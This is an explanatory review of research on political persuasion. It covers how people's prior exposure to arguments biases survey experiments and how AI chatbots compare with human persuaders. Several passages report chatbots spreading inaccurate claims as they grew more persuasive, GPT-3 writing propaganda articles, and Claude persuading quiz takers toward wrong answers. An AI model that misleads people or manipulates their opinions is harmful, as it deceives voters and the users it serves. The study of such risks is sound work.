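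Their laboratory study had 647 participants, mostly students, who attended four sessions about five days apart. One issue was a state-owned casino in Illinois. In the first three sessions, some participants read articles about its economic benefits, some read articles about addiction and debt, and some read nothing relevant. The researchers told some readers to judge how far each paragraph raised or lowered their support, which tends to produce strong opinions, and told others to rate how "dynamic" the writing was. In the last session, everyone rated the casino from 1 to 7 after a question that contained an argument for it, an argument against it or neither.

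In the last session, average support was 3.50 when the question included an opposing argument, 3.92 when it included none and 4.32 when it included a supporting one. Considered without the earlier sessions, these averages suggest that the arguments worked well. But among people who had judged the earlier articles for their effect on their own opinion, the argument made almost no difference, and all three averages were between 3.81 and 3.93.

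These people had been open to persuasion earlier. Those who had read favourable articles still averaged 4.47 after the opposing argument, and those who had read unfavourable ones averaged 3.15 after the supporting argument, compared with 3.96 for people who had received no articles, instructions or argument. Participants who had rated the style of the articles instead followed the latest argument, whatever they had read before, and the supporting argument raised their support by 0.55 points. The results were similar for the other issue, the USA Patriot Act, a law on surveillance and terrorism.

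Both groups had seen the same number of articles, so a perfect record of what people had read would not have predicted who would resist. It also mattered whether they had formed an opinion while reading. But the instruction to judge each paragraph strongly encouraged readers to form one, and few people read the news that way.

The other study took place outside the laboratory. During the 2006 election for governor of Illinois, the Republican candidate proposed a state-owned casino in Chicago. For two weeks the proposal took up 15% of the *Chicago Tribune*'s coverage of campaign issues, nearly all of it about the money the casino would raise. Coverage then shifted to corruption allegations, and in the last month the casino's share was 2%. On election day, Druckman and Leeper's teams questioned 338 people leaving polling stations and randomly varied the arguments in the question.

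Across all voters, the economic argument raised support for the casino and the social argument lowered it. Among the 111 voters who scored above the median both for reading the newspaper and for tending to form opinions, neither argument had a detectable effect. These voters were also more favourable to the casino than other voters who had not read the economic argument immediately beforehand, as one would expect if the coverage two months earlier had persuaded them.

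This is weaker evidence than the laboratory study. Nobody randomised who read the newspaper, and people who follow the news and have many opinions may be hard to persuade on any subject. With 111 people spread over four versions of the question, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

### Messages people can guess, and effects that come out too large

People can be familiar with a message they have never seen. Slothuus (2015), in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, studied party cues, which tell people which party supports a policy. A typical experiment gives this information to one group and withholds it from another. According to a review that Slothuus cites, average effects in these experiments range from 3% to 43% of the opinion scale.

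Part of the reason may be that people in the control group often already know the party's position. Some have heard it in the news, and others infer it from the party's reputation. An American who reads about a plan to raise the minimum wage hardly needs to be told which party is behind it. In two experiments, Slothuus found that both kinds of prior knowledge greatly changed the effect of party cues, especially among people who were well informed about politics. An experiment can therefore find the smallest effect when parties have the most influence on opinion outside the experiment.

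Linos and Twist (2017), in *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments*, found that prior exposure can make effects look too large as well as too small. Researchers therefore can't assume their estimates are minimums. One possible cause of overestimates is earlier exposure to the other side's arguments. Suppose weeks of news about job losses have lowered support for a $15 minimum wage by 4 points. A message that answers the point about jobs might win back those 4 points and add 3 more. The experiment would find an effect of 7 points, but people who had never heard about job losses would move by only 3.

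Linos and Twist also found that clear information was more likely than unclear information to produce pretreatment effects. Simple arguments that have circulated widely are therefore among the hardest to evaluate in a survey experiment.

### Finding out what people have heard

Researchers can try to measure prior exposure or to avoid it. Each approach has its own gaps.

| Approach | What it misses | How asking could affect people |
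|---|---|---|
| Quiz on the relevant facts | People who know the facts but have never connected them | The answer options may supply the facts |
| Asking people to list the arguments they know | Arguments they would recognise but do not think of, or do not bother to type | Writing an argument down rehearses it |
| Showing arguments and asking which are familiar, with invented decoys among them | Arguments that people have met and forgotten | Everyone reads a version of the argument |
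| Asking which news people follow, then checking what it covered | Conversations, social media and anything they skipped | Very little, since the question need not mention the issue |
| Choosing an obscure issue | General arguments that people know from other issues | None, because there is nothing to ask |

A quiz on a topic may not show whether someone has already heard a particular argument about it. A retired accountant could pass a quiz on food stamps and low pay without having heard the argument that connects them, and a restaurant owner who has heard an argument about staff turnover many times might fail a quiz on that subject. Quiz scores also correlate with education and interest in politics, so a difference between high and low scorers may have little to do with whether they had heard the argument before.

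Asking participants to list arguments is better at revealing which ones they have in mind. But participants may list only some of the arguments they know, so a bored participant can look uninformed. Stating their views can also make people more extreme, as in the group discussions that Brauer and colleagues studied, so researchers should have the control group make the same list.

General questions, such as those Costello and colleagues asked about counterarguments to conspiracy theories, are quick to answer but do not identify any particular argument.

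Recognition checks are more specific, and the decoys give an estimate of how often people claim to know things they cannot have seen. Suppose 60% say they have met the real argument and 20% say the same of an equally plausible decoy. If people who have not met the real argument also claim it 20% of the time, and everyone who has met it recognises it, the true share is:

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 50%

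One in six of those who claimed to know the argument is then mistaken. If the argument moves people by 8 points when it is new to them and by 2 when it is familiar, the group that claims to know it will move by 3, and the measured gap will be 5 points instead of 6. Forgetting narrows the gap further, because some people who have heard the argument before are counted among those to whom it is new. The correction also depends on the decoy. Nobody will claim to know an absurd one, and one written by a language model may be an argument that people have heard.

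Using an obscure issue avoids these errors, but people usually have weak opinions about such issues. Any message may therefore move them a long way, and the result may not carry over to abortion or immigration. Participants may also recognise a stock argument, such as that a regulation will lead to job losses, even if they have never heard of the regulation.

Questions about prior exposure can distort the results whether researchers ask them before or after the message. If they ask after, false memories of having known the content all along will affect only the people who read it. If they ask before, a recognition check exposes the control group to part of the argument. Suppose the message shifts attitudes by 6 points, and the one-sentence version in the check is enough to produce 2 of them. The control group then also shifts by 2 points, and the measured effect is 4 points instead of 6.

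Asking these questions several days earlier, among questions on other subjects, should weaken the reminder but may not remove it, since seeing a headline once can still make it more believable a week later. Researchers can find out how much the questions matter by asking only a random half of the participants and comparing the treatment effect in the two halves, as Jordan and colleagues did with the first rating.

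Even an accurate measure of prior exposure can show only that a message works less well on people who already know it. Those people may also differ in age or interest in the news, so researchers have to randomise the earlier exposure as well to show that familiarity is the cause.

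## Comparison messages that hold content constant

Because prior exposure is hard to measure, researchers can try to control for it by giving the comparison group a message with the same familiar arguments. If the other group's views still change more, those arguments cannot explain the difference.

### Five comparisons

Suppose an AI-written message about the minimum wage moves readers by 6 points compared with no message. Of these, 0.5 come from doing any task with a chatbot, 1 from hearing someone state a position, 2.5 from arguments that campaigns already use, 1.5 from additional arguments, and 0.5 from the wording. The message's effect is then 5.5 points compared with a chat about something else, 4.5 compared with a bare statement of the position, 2 compared with an existing campaign message, and 0.5 compared with the same arguments in other words.

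All five numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. (The example assumes that the parts simply add up, which, as with enthymemes, they may not.)

| What the comparison group gets | Question the experiment answers | How familiarity can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How far does the message move people in total? | New arguments, reminders and repetition all count together |
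| A chat or text on an unrelated subject | What does the message add to taking part in a similar task? | Only one group spends time thinking about the issue |
| The position without arguments | What do the arguments add? | Some people already know the arguments, and readers of the full message meet the claim more often |
| An existing human message | Does AI persuade better than what campaigns already use? | People may know the human message but not the AI one |
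| The same arguments in another form | Does delivery, wording or authorship matter? | The arguments cancel out, so the result cannot show whether they were new |

None of these comparisons shows which arguments are new to a particular reader. The 2.5 points from campaign arguments might come mostly from people who had missed the campaign.

### Unrelated tasks and bare positions

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used two active controls in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Some people had a six-turn chat with GPT-4 about board games, and others read a single message on the same topic. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, so the researchers combined them. Chatting with an AI about something unrelated to politics does not seem to change political opinions much.

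An active control also helps keep the groups comparable, because a chat takes more effort than a video and more people quit. In the second experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), up to 2.9% of people in a chatbot group gave no final rating, compared with 0.1% of those who watched an unrelated video. If the people who quit disliked the argument, those who remained would look more persuaded than the full group was. The gap is small here, but it could matter in a longer conversation.

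A control chat about board games does not account for the effect of thinking about the issue. People who discuss immigration for several minutes may remember things they already knew about it, which the control group has no reason to do. A chatbot that asked about immigration without taking a side would be a closer match, although people might become more extreme just by explaining their views.

Researchers can measure what arguments add by giving the comparison group only the position. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues came close to this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), an experiment with 8,221 American adults. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and summed up each one's thesis in a sentence. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

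GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each subject. Its instructions contained one or two sentences from the original that made the main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. Each participant rated the theses of four articles without reading them, and rated the other two theses after reading an article on each subject.

Among people who saw only the thesis, 24.4% agreed with it. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 version. The original articles therefore raised agreement by 23 percentage points over the thesis alone, and the GPT-3 versions raised it by 19.1 points.

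Some of the difference between GPT-3 and the propagandists came from what the articles claimed. Someone on the research team read all 18 GPT-3 articles and found two that never made the claim in the thesis. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Goldstein and colleagues also rewrote the instructions in better English and picked the most persuasive of the three resulting articles on each subject. Agreement then reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Some of this is luck, because they picked the articles using the same answers they reported. If three articles are equally persuasive and each result has a typical chance error of 2.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2 points better than it is, on average.

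The experiment compared GPT-3 with human propagandists in December 2021, so that comparison is now dated. Its design is still useful, but the comparison group saw the claim only in the survey question, while people who read an article saw it there and again in the question.

Repetition alone could explain part of the effect. In a meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues estimated the illusory truth effect for headlines at 0.17 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would raise agreement from 24.4% to about 30%, an increase roughly a quarter as large as the one the original articles produced. Researchers could subtract the effect of repetition by having another group read the thesis once on its own before rating it.

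The theses were also factual claims, several as obscure as the one about Saudi Arabia, so the 23 points are a poor guide to how much an article could change opinions on the minimum wage.

### Human messages as the standard

A regulator may care less about an AI message's total effect than about whether that effect exceeds what campaigns can already achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports tests of seven models on 19,145 people and concludes that the models outperform campaign advertisements. Only four of the models were compared directly with an advertisement, and only on one issue.

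That test took place in August 2025. Participants talked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, watched a 43-second advertisement, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbots and the advertisement argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbots raised the share of participants who supported this by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5.

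The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead took the 9.7-point effect that Chen and colleagues had measured for that advertisement and reweighted it to fit the new sample. This reduced it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots' lead is therefore 7.7 points with the reweighting and 3.9 without it.

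In November 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and retested Grok 4, this time without an advertisement. Claude had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok the smallest, at 11.8. The figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because these chatbots argued against whatever view the participant held, whereas the earlier ones argued for the same side with every participant.

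When a study compares a chatbot with an advertisement that has run widely, many participants may already have seen the advertisement. Suppose the two use different arguments of equal quality, and each argument moves opinion by 6 points among people who have not heard it and by 2 points among people who have. If 70% of participants have already seen the advertisement and nobody has heard the chatbot's argument, the advertisement moves opinion by 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points on average and the chatbot by 6. The chatbot looks almost twice as persuasive, although its argument is no better.

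A campaign might still prefer the chatbot for its new arguments, but it could get the same benefit from a new advertisement. If the chatbot repeated the existing advertisement's arguments, most of its lead would disappear because those arguments would already be familiar.

Nobody knows how far this applies to the immigration advertisement, because the reported background questions covered politics and demographics, not whether people had seen the advertisement or heard its arguments. There is reason to wonder whether they had, because Chen and colleagues had tested the same 43-second video against Claude 3.7 Sonnet five months earlier.

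| Effect compared with an unrelated video | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, share supporting the policy | +20.3 points | +20.3 points |
| Advertisement, share supporting the policy | +19.1 points | +13.5 points |
| Chatbots, average on a five-point scale | +0.48 | +0.57 |
| Advertisement, average on a five-point scale | +0.51 | +0.42 |

In March the chatbot and the advertisement were about equal, and by August the chatbots were ahead. The advertisement's decline accounts for all of the change on the first measure and about half on the second. Its fall of 5.6 points is larger than chance would usually produce.

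More people may have come across its arguments by August, but the August participants were also more favourable to the policy beforehand, averaging 2.83 out of 5 compared with about 2.6 in March. Whatever the cause, the result is weaker evidence of progress in AI persuasion than the August figures alone suggest.

The advertisement was also much shorter. It lasted 43 seconds, which is about 110 words at an ordinary speaking pace, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. Limiting an AI to human speed and length requires a different experiment, which the next section describes.

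Choosing a stronger human message makes the test harder but doesn't match the arguments. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues used a three-minute video because it had worked well in earlier research. The video shows a teacher talking about gifted students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had instructions for answering objections about legal status, crime and incentives to cross the border. The video raised support by 0.35 on a five-point scale and the chatbots by 0.36, so two quite different sets of arguments had nearly the same effect.

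Another way to strengthen the human side of the comparison is to pay the human persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a quiz while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was promoting 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the paid humans. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% compared with 35.4%) than for right ones. Payment makes it less likely that the humans did worse for lack of effort, but trivia questions are very different from political opinions that people have held for years.

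*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined comparisons of this kind from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and human persuaders did equally well, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average describes older systems.

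The average also combines very different comparisons. About 76% of the variation among the 12 results was beyond what chance would explain. The human side included foreign propaganda, campaign advertisements, paid quiz partners and messages about vaccination. One study measured how effective people thought the messages were, rather than whether they persuaded anyone. An average close to zero can therefore mean that AI is more persuasive than weak human messages and less persuasive than strong ones.

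Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of interaction and the subject together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But none of these factors was significant on its own, and with only 12 results, a formula with several factors can fit well by chance.

Comparing AI models with each other avoids some of these problems, because they can have the same instructions and format. In the August experiment, Claude and Grok wrote messages of about the same length, with medians of 644 and 648 words. Claude moved opinion on immigration by 0.64 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.51 for Grok. Length cannot explain the difference, but the models may have chosen different arguments.

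### The same arguments delivered differently

Argyle and colleagues tried to vary the delivery of a message without varying its arguments. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on the role of politics in schools. It used one of four strategies:

- A single general message.
- A single message adapted to the reader's background, such as age, religion and party.
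- A six-turn conversation in which it argued directly for the other side.
- A six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which it asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves.

Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between strategies, but neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the single general message.

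To compare the texts' arguments, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise each one in a sentence. A program turned each summary into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, then reduced the lists to points on a two-dimensional map. The researchers coloured the points by strategy only after mapping them. The full texts had formed a separate cluster for each strategy, but the summaries overlapped across strategies, and only the liberal and conservative arguments formed separate clusters.

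If the arguments were the same, tailoring and conversation added little to them, and most of the effect came from what the messages had in common. This fits the idea that content matters more than delivery. But we can't tell from this whether the content was new, because the four deliveries could have had equal effects either by reminding people of a familiar argument or by teaching them a new one.

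In the motivational interview, GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so it had to work with what people already believed, much as the rhetorical tradition recommends. This was often the weakest strategy, and on immigration it did not significantly change attitudes. The result hints that new arguments help, but the interview may also have been weaker because GPT-4 mostly asked questions and never made a direct case.

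The interview also reveals a weakness in the check on content, because its summaries overlapped with the others even though the chatbot was supposed to supply no arguments of its own. A model asked to name the core argument of a conversation will probably name one even if nobody made one. A one-sentence summary can also hide differences. "A higher minimum wage would help workers and taxpayers" could summarize both a message about rent and a message about food stamps. The check makes large differences in content unlikely, but it cannot show that the four groups read the same arguments.

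Experiments with labels hold content constant by showing people the same text under different labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

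Support rose by 9.74 points on average, but this before-and-after change is not a treatment effect. The comparison between labels is sound. The AI label lowered the final rating by 1.04 points compared with the human label, and the margin of error ranged from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase. Ratings with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points.

Most people believed what the researchers told them, including 94.6% of those with the AI label. The label may have mattered more to older participants, whose ratings were about 3 points lower with the AI label than with the human one.

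Chen and colleagues found much the same in conversation. In their first experiment, some chatbots introduced themselves as an AI and others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. The difference between them was 0.00 on the five-point scale. Unlike in the label experiment, the texts were not identical. The chatbots typically wrote 233 words as Nicole and 286 as an AI.

When an AI message and a human message differ by 5 points or more, the main reason is therefore probably the texts themselves rather than beliefs about who wrote them. However, Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views, and a label might matter more on an issue where readers already distrust one side.

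### The same subject with different facts

Most comparisons between AI and human texts match only the subject. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal-slanted and conservative-slanted versions. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

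Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The default AI summaries raised the average by 0.10 and the liberal ones by 0.21, while the conservative ones lowered it by 0.11. These shifts equal about 2.5, 5 and 3 points on a 0–100 scale.

The default result is the most striking because nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone, but it is fragile. The effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in any of these groups. Because no group read nothing, the experiment also cannot show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right.

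Shu and colleagues attribute the differences to framing because all the summaries were factually accurate, but accurate summaries can contain different facts. If one mentions why the Seattle workers went on strike and another describes how the strike disrupted the city, the summaries differ in information as well as framing. Few people know much about either event, so most of those facts would be new to readers. To isolate framing, the researchers would have had to include the same facts in every version.

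The liberal and conservative versions are a closer comparison, because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up about 8 points apart on a 0–100 scale. This is good evidence that slant can matter in an accurate text, but a model can slant a summary by leaving things out.

Some pairs of texts on the same subject differ much more than others. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Many pairs were very similar, but a considerable number diverged, and the political differences appeared mainly in the divergent pairs. An experiment that chose pairs at random would mix near-copies with articles that had little in common except their title.

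Matching messages by subject is still sometimes worth doing. *Generative propaganda* reports a survey experiment with articles that a state-backed propaganda site published before and after it began to use AI. The site's choice of subjects changed at the same time, so the researchers used only articles about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Otherwise they might have mistaken the effect of a change in subject for an effect of AI. But articles matched by subject can still contain many different arguments.

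### Checking whether the arguments match

Human and AI writers tend to choose different material. Gallegos and colleagues report that participants in the research for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* described the AI messages as logical and based on evidence, and the human messages as more likely to use vivid images and personal stories. Two messages can therefore support the same policy, such as a $15 minimum wage, without sharing any arguments, as when one tells a cleaner's story and the other presents a table of wages.

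Tone can differ even when the position is fixed. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, human and AI partners both had to promote a given answer, but an analysis of their language suggested that the AI expressed more conviction, which may explain some of its advantage.

Holding one feature of a message constant can also change another. With a limit of 200 words, a writer who needs 40 words per argument can make five arguments, while one who needs 25 can make eight. If researchers instead give both writers the same arguments, the second writer's message will be shorter. Researchers have to decide which difference to accept, and then report it.

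The order of the arguments is easier to control. A message that opens with its strongest point may do better among people who stop reading halfway. Researchers can randomise the order in both messages if each argument makes sense on its own.

To match messages by argument, researchers first need a list of the arguments the messages make. For the minimum wage, one entry might be "full-time pay of $15,000 does not cover rent", and another "taxpayers are topping up low wages through food stamps". Each entry needs a reason as well as a conclusion, because otherwise every message in favour of the policy would count as making the same argument. A language model can propose the list, but people should check it against a sample of the texts for arguments the model has missed, merged or invented.

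Two coders then mark which arguments each text contains, without knowing who or what wrote it. Even with the author's name removed, a phrase such as "I'm an AI assistant" reveals the source, and the style may too. To avoid this, the coders can work from plain restatements of each claim. They still need to compare some of these with the original texts, because a model that restates a vague message may make it clearer than it was.

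The coders will agree fairly often by chance, especially about arguments that few texts contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each coder finds the food stamp argument in 10% of the texts, and they agree on 90% of all texts. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so the agreement is much less impressive than the 90% suggests.

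Once the arguments are coded, researchers can calculate the overlap between two messages by dividing the number of arguments they share by the number that appear in either. If an advertisement makes two arguments, a chatbot makes six, and they share one, the overlap is 1/7, or 14%, even though both take the same position on the same subject. Researchers can then rewrite the messages until they make the same arguments, or at least report the overlap alongside the treatment effect.

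Coding for strategy is a different task and is hard to interpret, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* illustrates. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini batches of conversations from more and less persuasive groups and asked it what might explain the difference. This produced ten strategies, such as appealing to values and validating the user's feelings. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy from 1 to 5, and a human assistant reviewed 100 of them. The human and AI ratings were positively correlated for all ten strategies, but agreement was lower for some, such as hedging.

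Suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.38 more movement on the five-point attitude scale, while challenging or rebutting the participant was associated with 0.33 less. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has been persuaded, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who hasn't. The ratings may therefore reflect the results of persuasion as much as its causes, as the researchers acknowledge.

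Coding the arguments in a conversation has the same problem, because the participant's replies influence which arguments the chatbot makes. For example, someone who objects to the cost hears about taxes, while someone who objects on grounds of fairness hears about hard work. Researchers can compare the argument lists of two groups of conversations, but they cannot treat an individual argument as randomly assigned to the people who heard it. Fixed messages avoid this problem but leave out the back-and-forth that makes a chatbot different from a leaflet.

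## Whether new information explains AI persuasion

In several of the largest experiments, AI changed people's political opinions most when it stated many facts. This may be because people learned something new, but a chatbot that states 30 facts also writes more than one that states 10, seems better prepared, and is more likely to remind people of something they already knew.

### Persuading with facts

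The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the main evidence that information matters. They tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues and gave each chatbot one of eight instructions about how to persuade. These included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and drawing out the participant's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

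The instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the participant never added more than 1 point.

The researchers also measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger persuasive effects, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot, and for 75% among models as their developers had trained them.

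One result fits this pattern less well. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then had some chatbots write at least 12 versions of each reply and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised the effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as more relevant facts or better wording.

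Conversation also persuaded people more than a fixed text did. People who talked with GPT-4o moved 2.9 points further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation. The results may differ because the conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged seven turns, which left room for far more material than 200 words. If conversation worked better because it contained more, a longer text might have done as well.

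The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained more false claims (about 6.6, compared with 0.9), but they also contained more true ones (15.5, compared with 4.7), so the comparison doesn't show that the false claims made them more persuasive.

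### Three elections

If AI persuades people by giving them new information, it should have more effect when it talks about politicians they know less well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with a chatbot that supported that candidate than with one that supported the rival.

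| Election | Candidate | Effect on vote choice (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

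The effects in Canada and Poland were two to four times as large as those in the United States. In the published reviews of the study, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee described presidential nominees as among the best-known figures in politics. On the Bayesian account, people who already know a lot about the candidates should change their views less, which would explain the gap between the countries.

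The differences within each country give this explanation little support. Nawrocki, a historian who had never held elected office, was much less familiar to Polish voters than Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw and runner-up in the previous presidential election. Carney had entered electoral politics only months before the vote, while Poilievre had been in parliament for two decades. In both Poland and Canada, the effect was larger for the more established politician, although the margins of error overlap. The United States was the only country where the effect was larger for the less familiar candidate, and the difference there was small.

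This isn't a clean test either, because any of the conversations could include criticism of the rival, and learning something bad about Nawrocki might move a voter toward Trzaskowski. The countries also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge. American voters had essentially two choices and often feel strongly attached to a party, whereas Canadians and Poles could switch from several other parties or candidates. Lin and colleagues would have needed to vary how much people knew about a candidate to separate these explanations.

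The American results also suggest that AI affects supporters and opponents differently. Conversations changed candidate preferences mainly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and made supporters more likely to say they would vote. Among supporters who were not already certain to vote, a chatbot that backed their candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting more than one that backed the opponent, by 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 points for Trump supporters. These supporters may have learned new reasons to vote, or the chatbot may have strengthened views they already held. In Canada, there was no significant overall effect on the stated likelihood of voting.

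### Taking the facts away

Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the effect on voting for Poilievre by 6.9 points, leaving about 2.9. For the other three candidates, the ban made no significant difference to vote choice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* notes that forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse at conversation in general. A chatbot that dodges every factual question could seem evasive and so persuade fewer voters, even if nobody would have learned anything from the answers.

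Costello and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed, with 1,297 participants across the versions. The conversations still reduced belief when the AI stated that its goal was to change people's minds, when participants had to debate it, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

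The effect also persisted when the AI was concise. If the effect depended on the number of claims, shorter replies should have weakened it considerably. But each version had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. A conspiracy theory may also depend on one or two claims, so a short reply that addresses them could be enough, whereas people have many different reasons for their view of a tax or a benefit.

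These experiments show that evidence can be necessary for persuasion, but they don't show that it has to be new, because a chatbot that gives no facts can neither teach people anything new nor remind them of what they already know.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) kept the available arguments the same and varied how people received them. Walter tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. Participants talked with GPT-4o, talked with a person who would earn $1 for changing their mind, or read a text made up of ten arguments. GPT-4o and the human persuaders had the same ten arguments, although the humans could ignore them.

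The three groups did not differ significantly. The text did best numerically, although people enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt it addressed their concerns best. A typical AI conversation used four of the listed arguments and a typical human conversation two, so doubling the number of arguments had no clear benefit. People in all three groups moved towards the middle, but some of that movement may be regression to the mean, because Walter had excluded everyone who started in the middle.

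Walter also found that AI conversations with more arguments changed people's views less. This is probably weak evidence about the effect of adding an argument, since a chatbot is likely to keep arguing with someone it hasn't persuaded.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 dialogue experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had much better reasons to try hard. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a persuader and rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

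The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

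| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every group, and no individual human did better than the average AI conversation once the researchers allowed for chance. The last row covers 43 debaters who came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

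A difference in tone does not seem to explain AI's lead. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggested that AI persuades partly by expressing more conviction. In these experiments, AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. Human persuaders also did no better when they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening than when they relied on facts.

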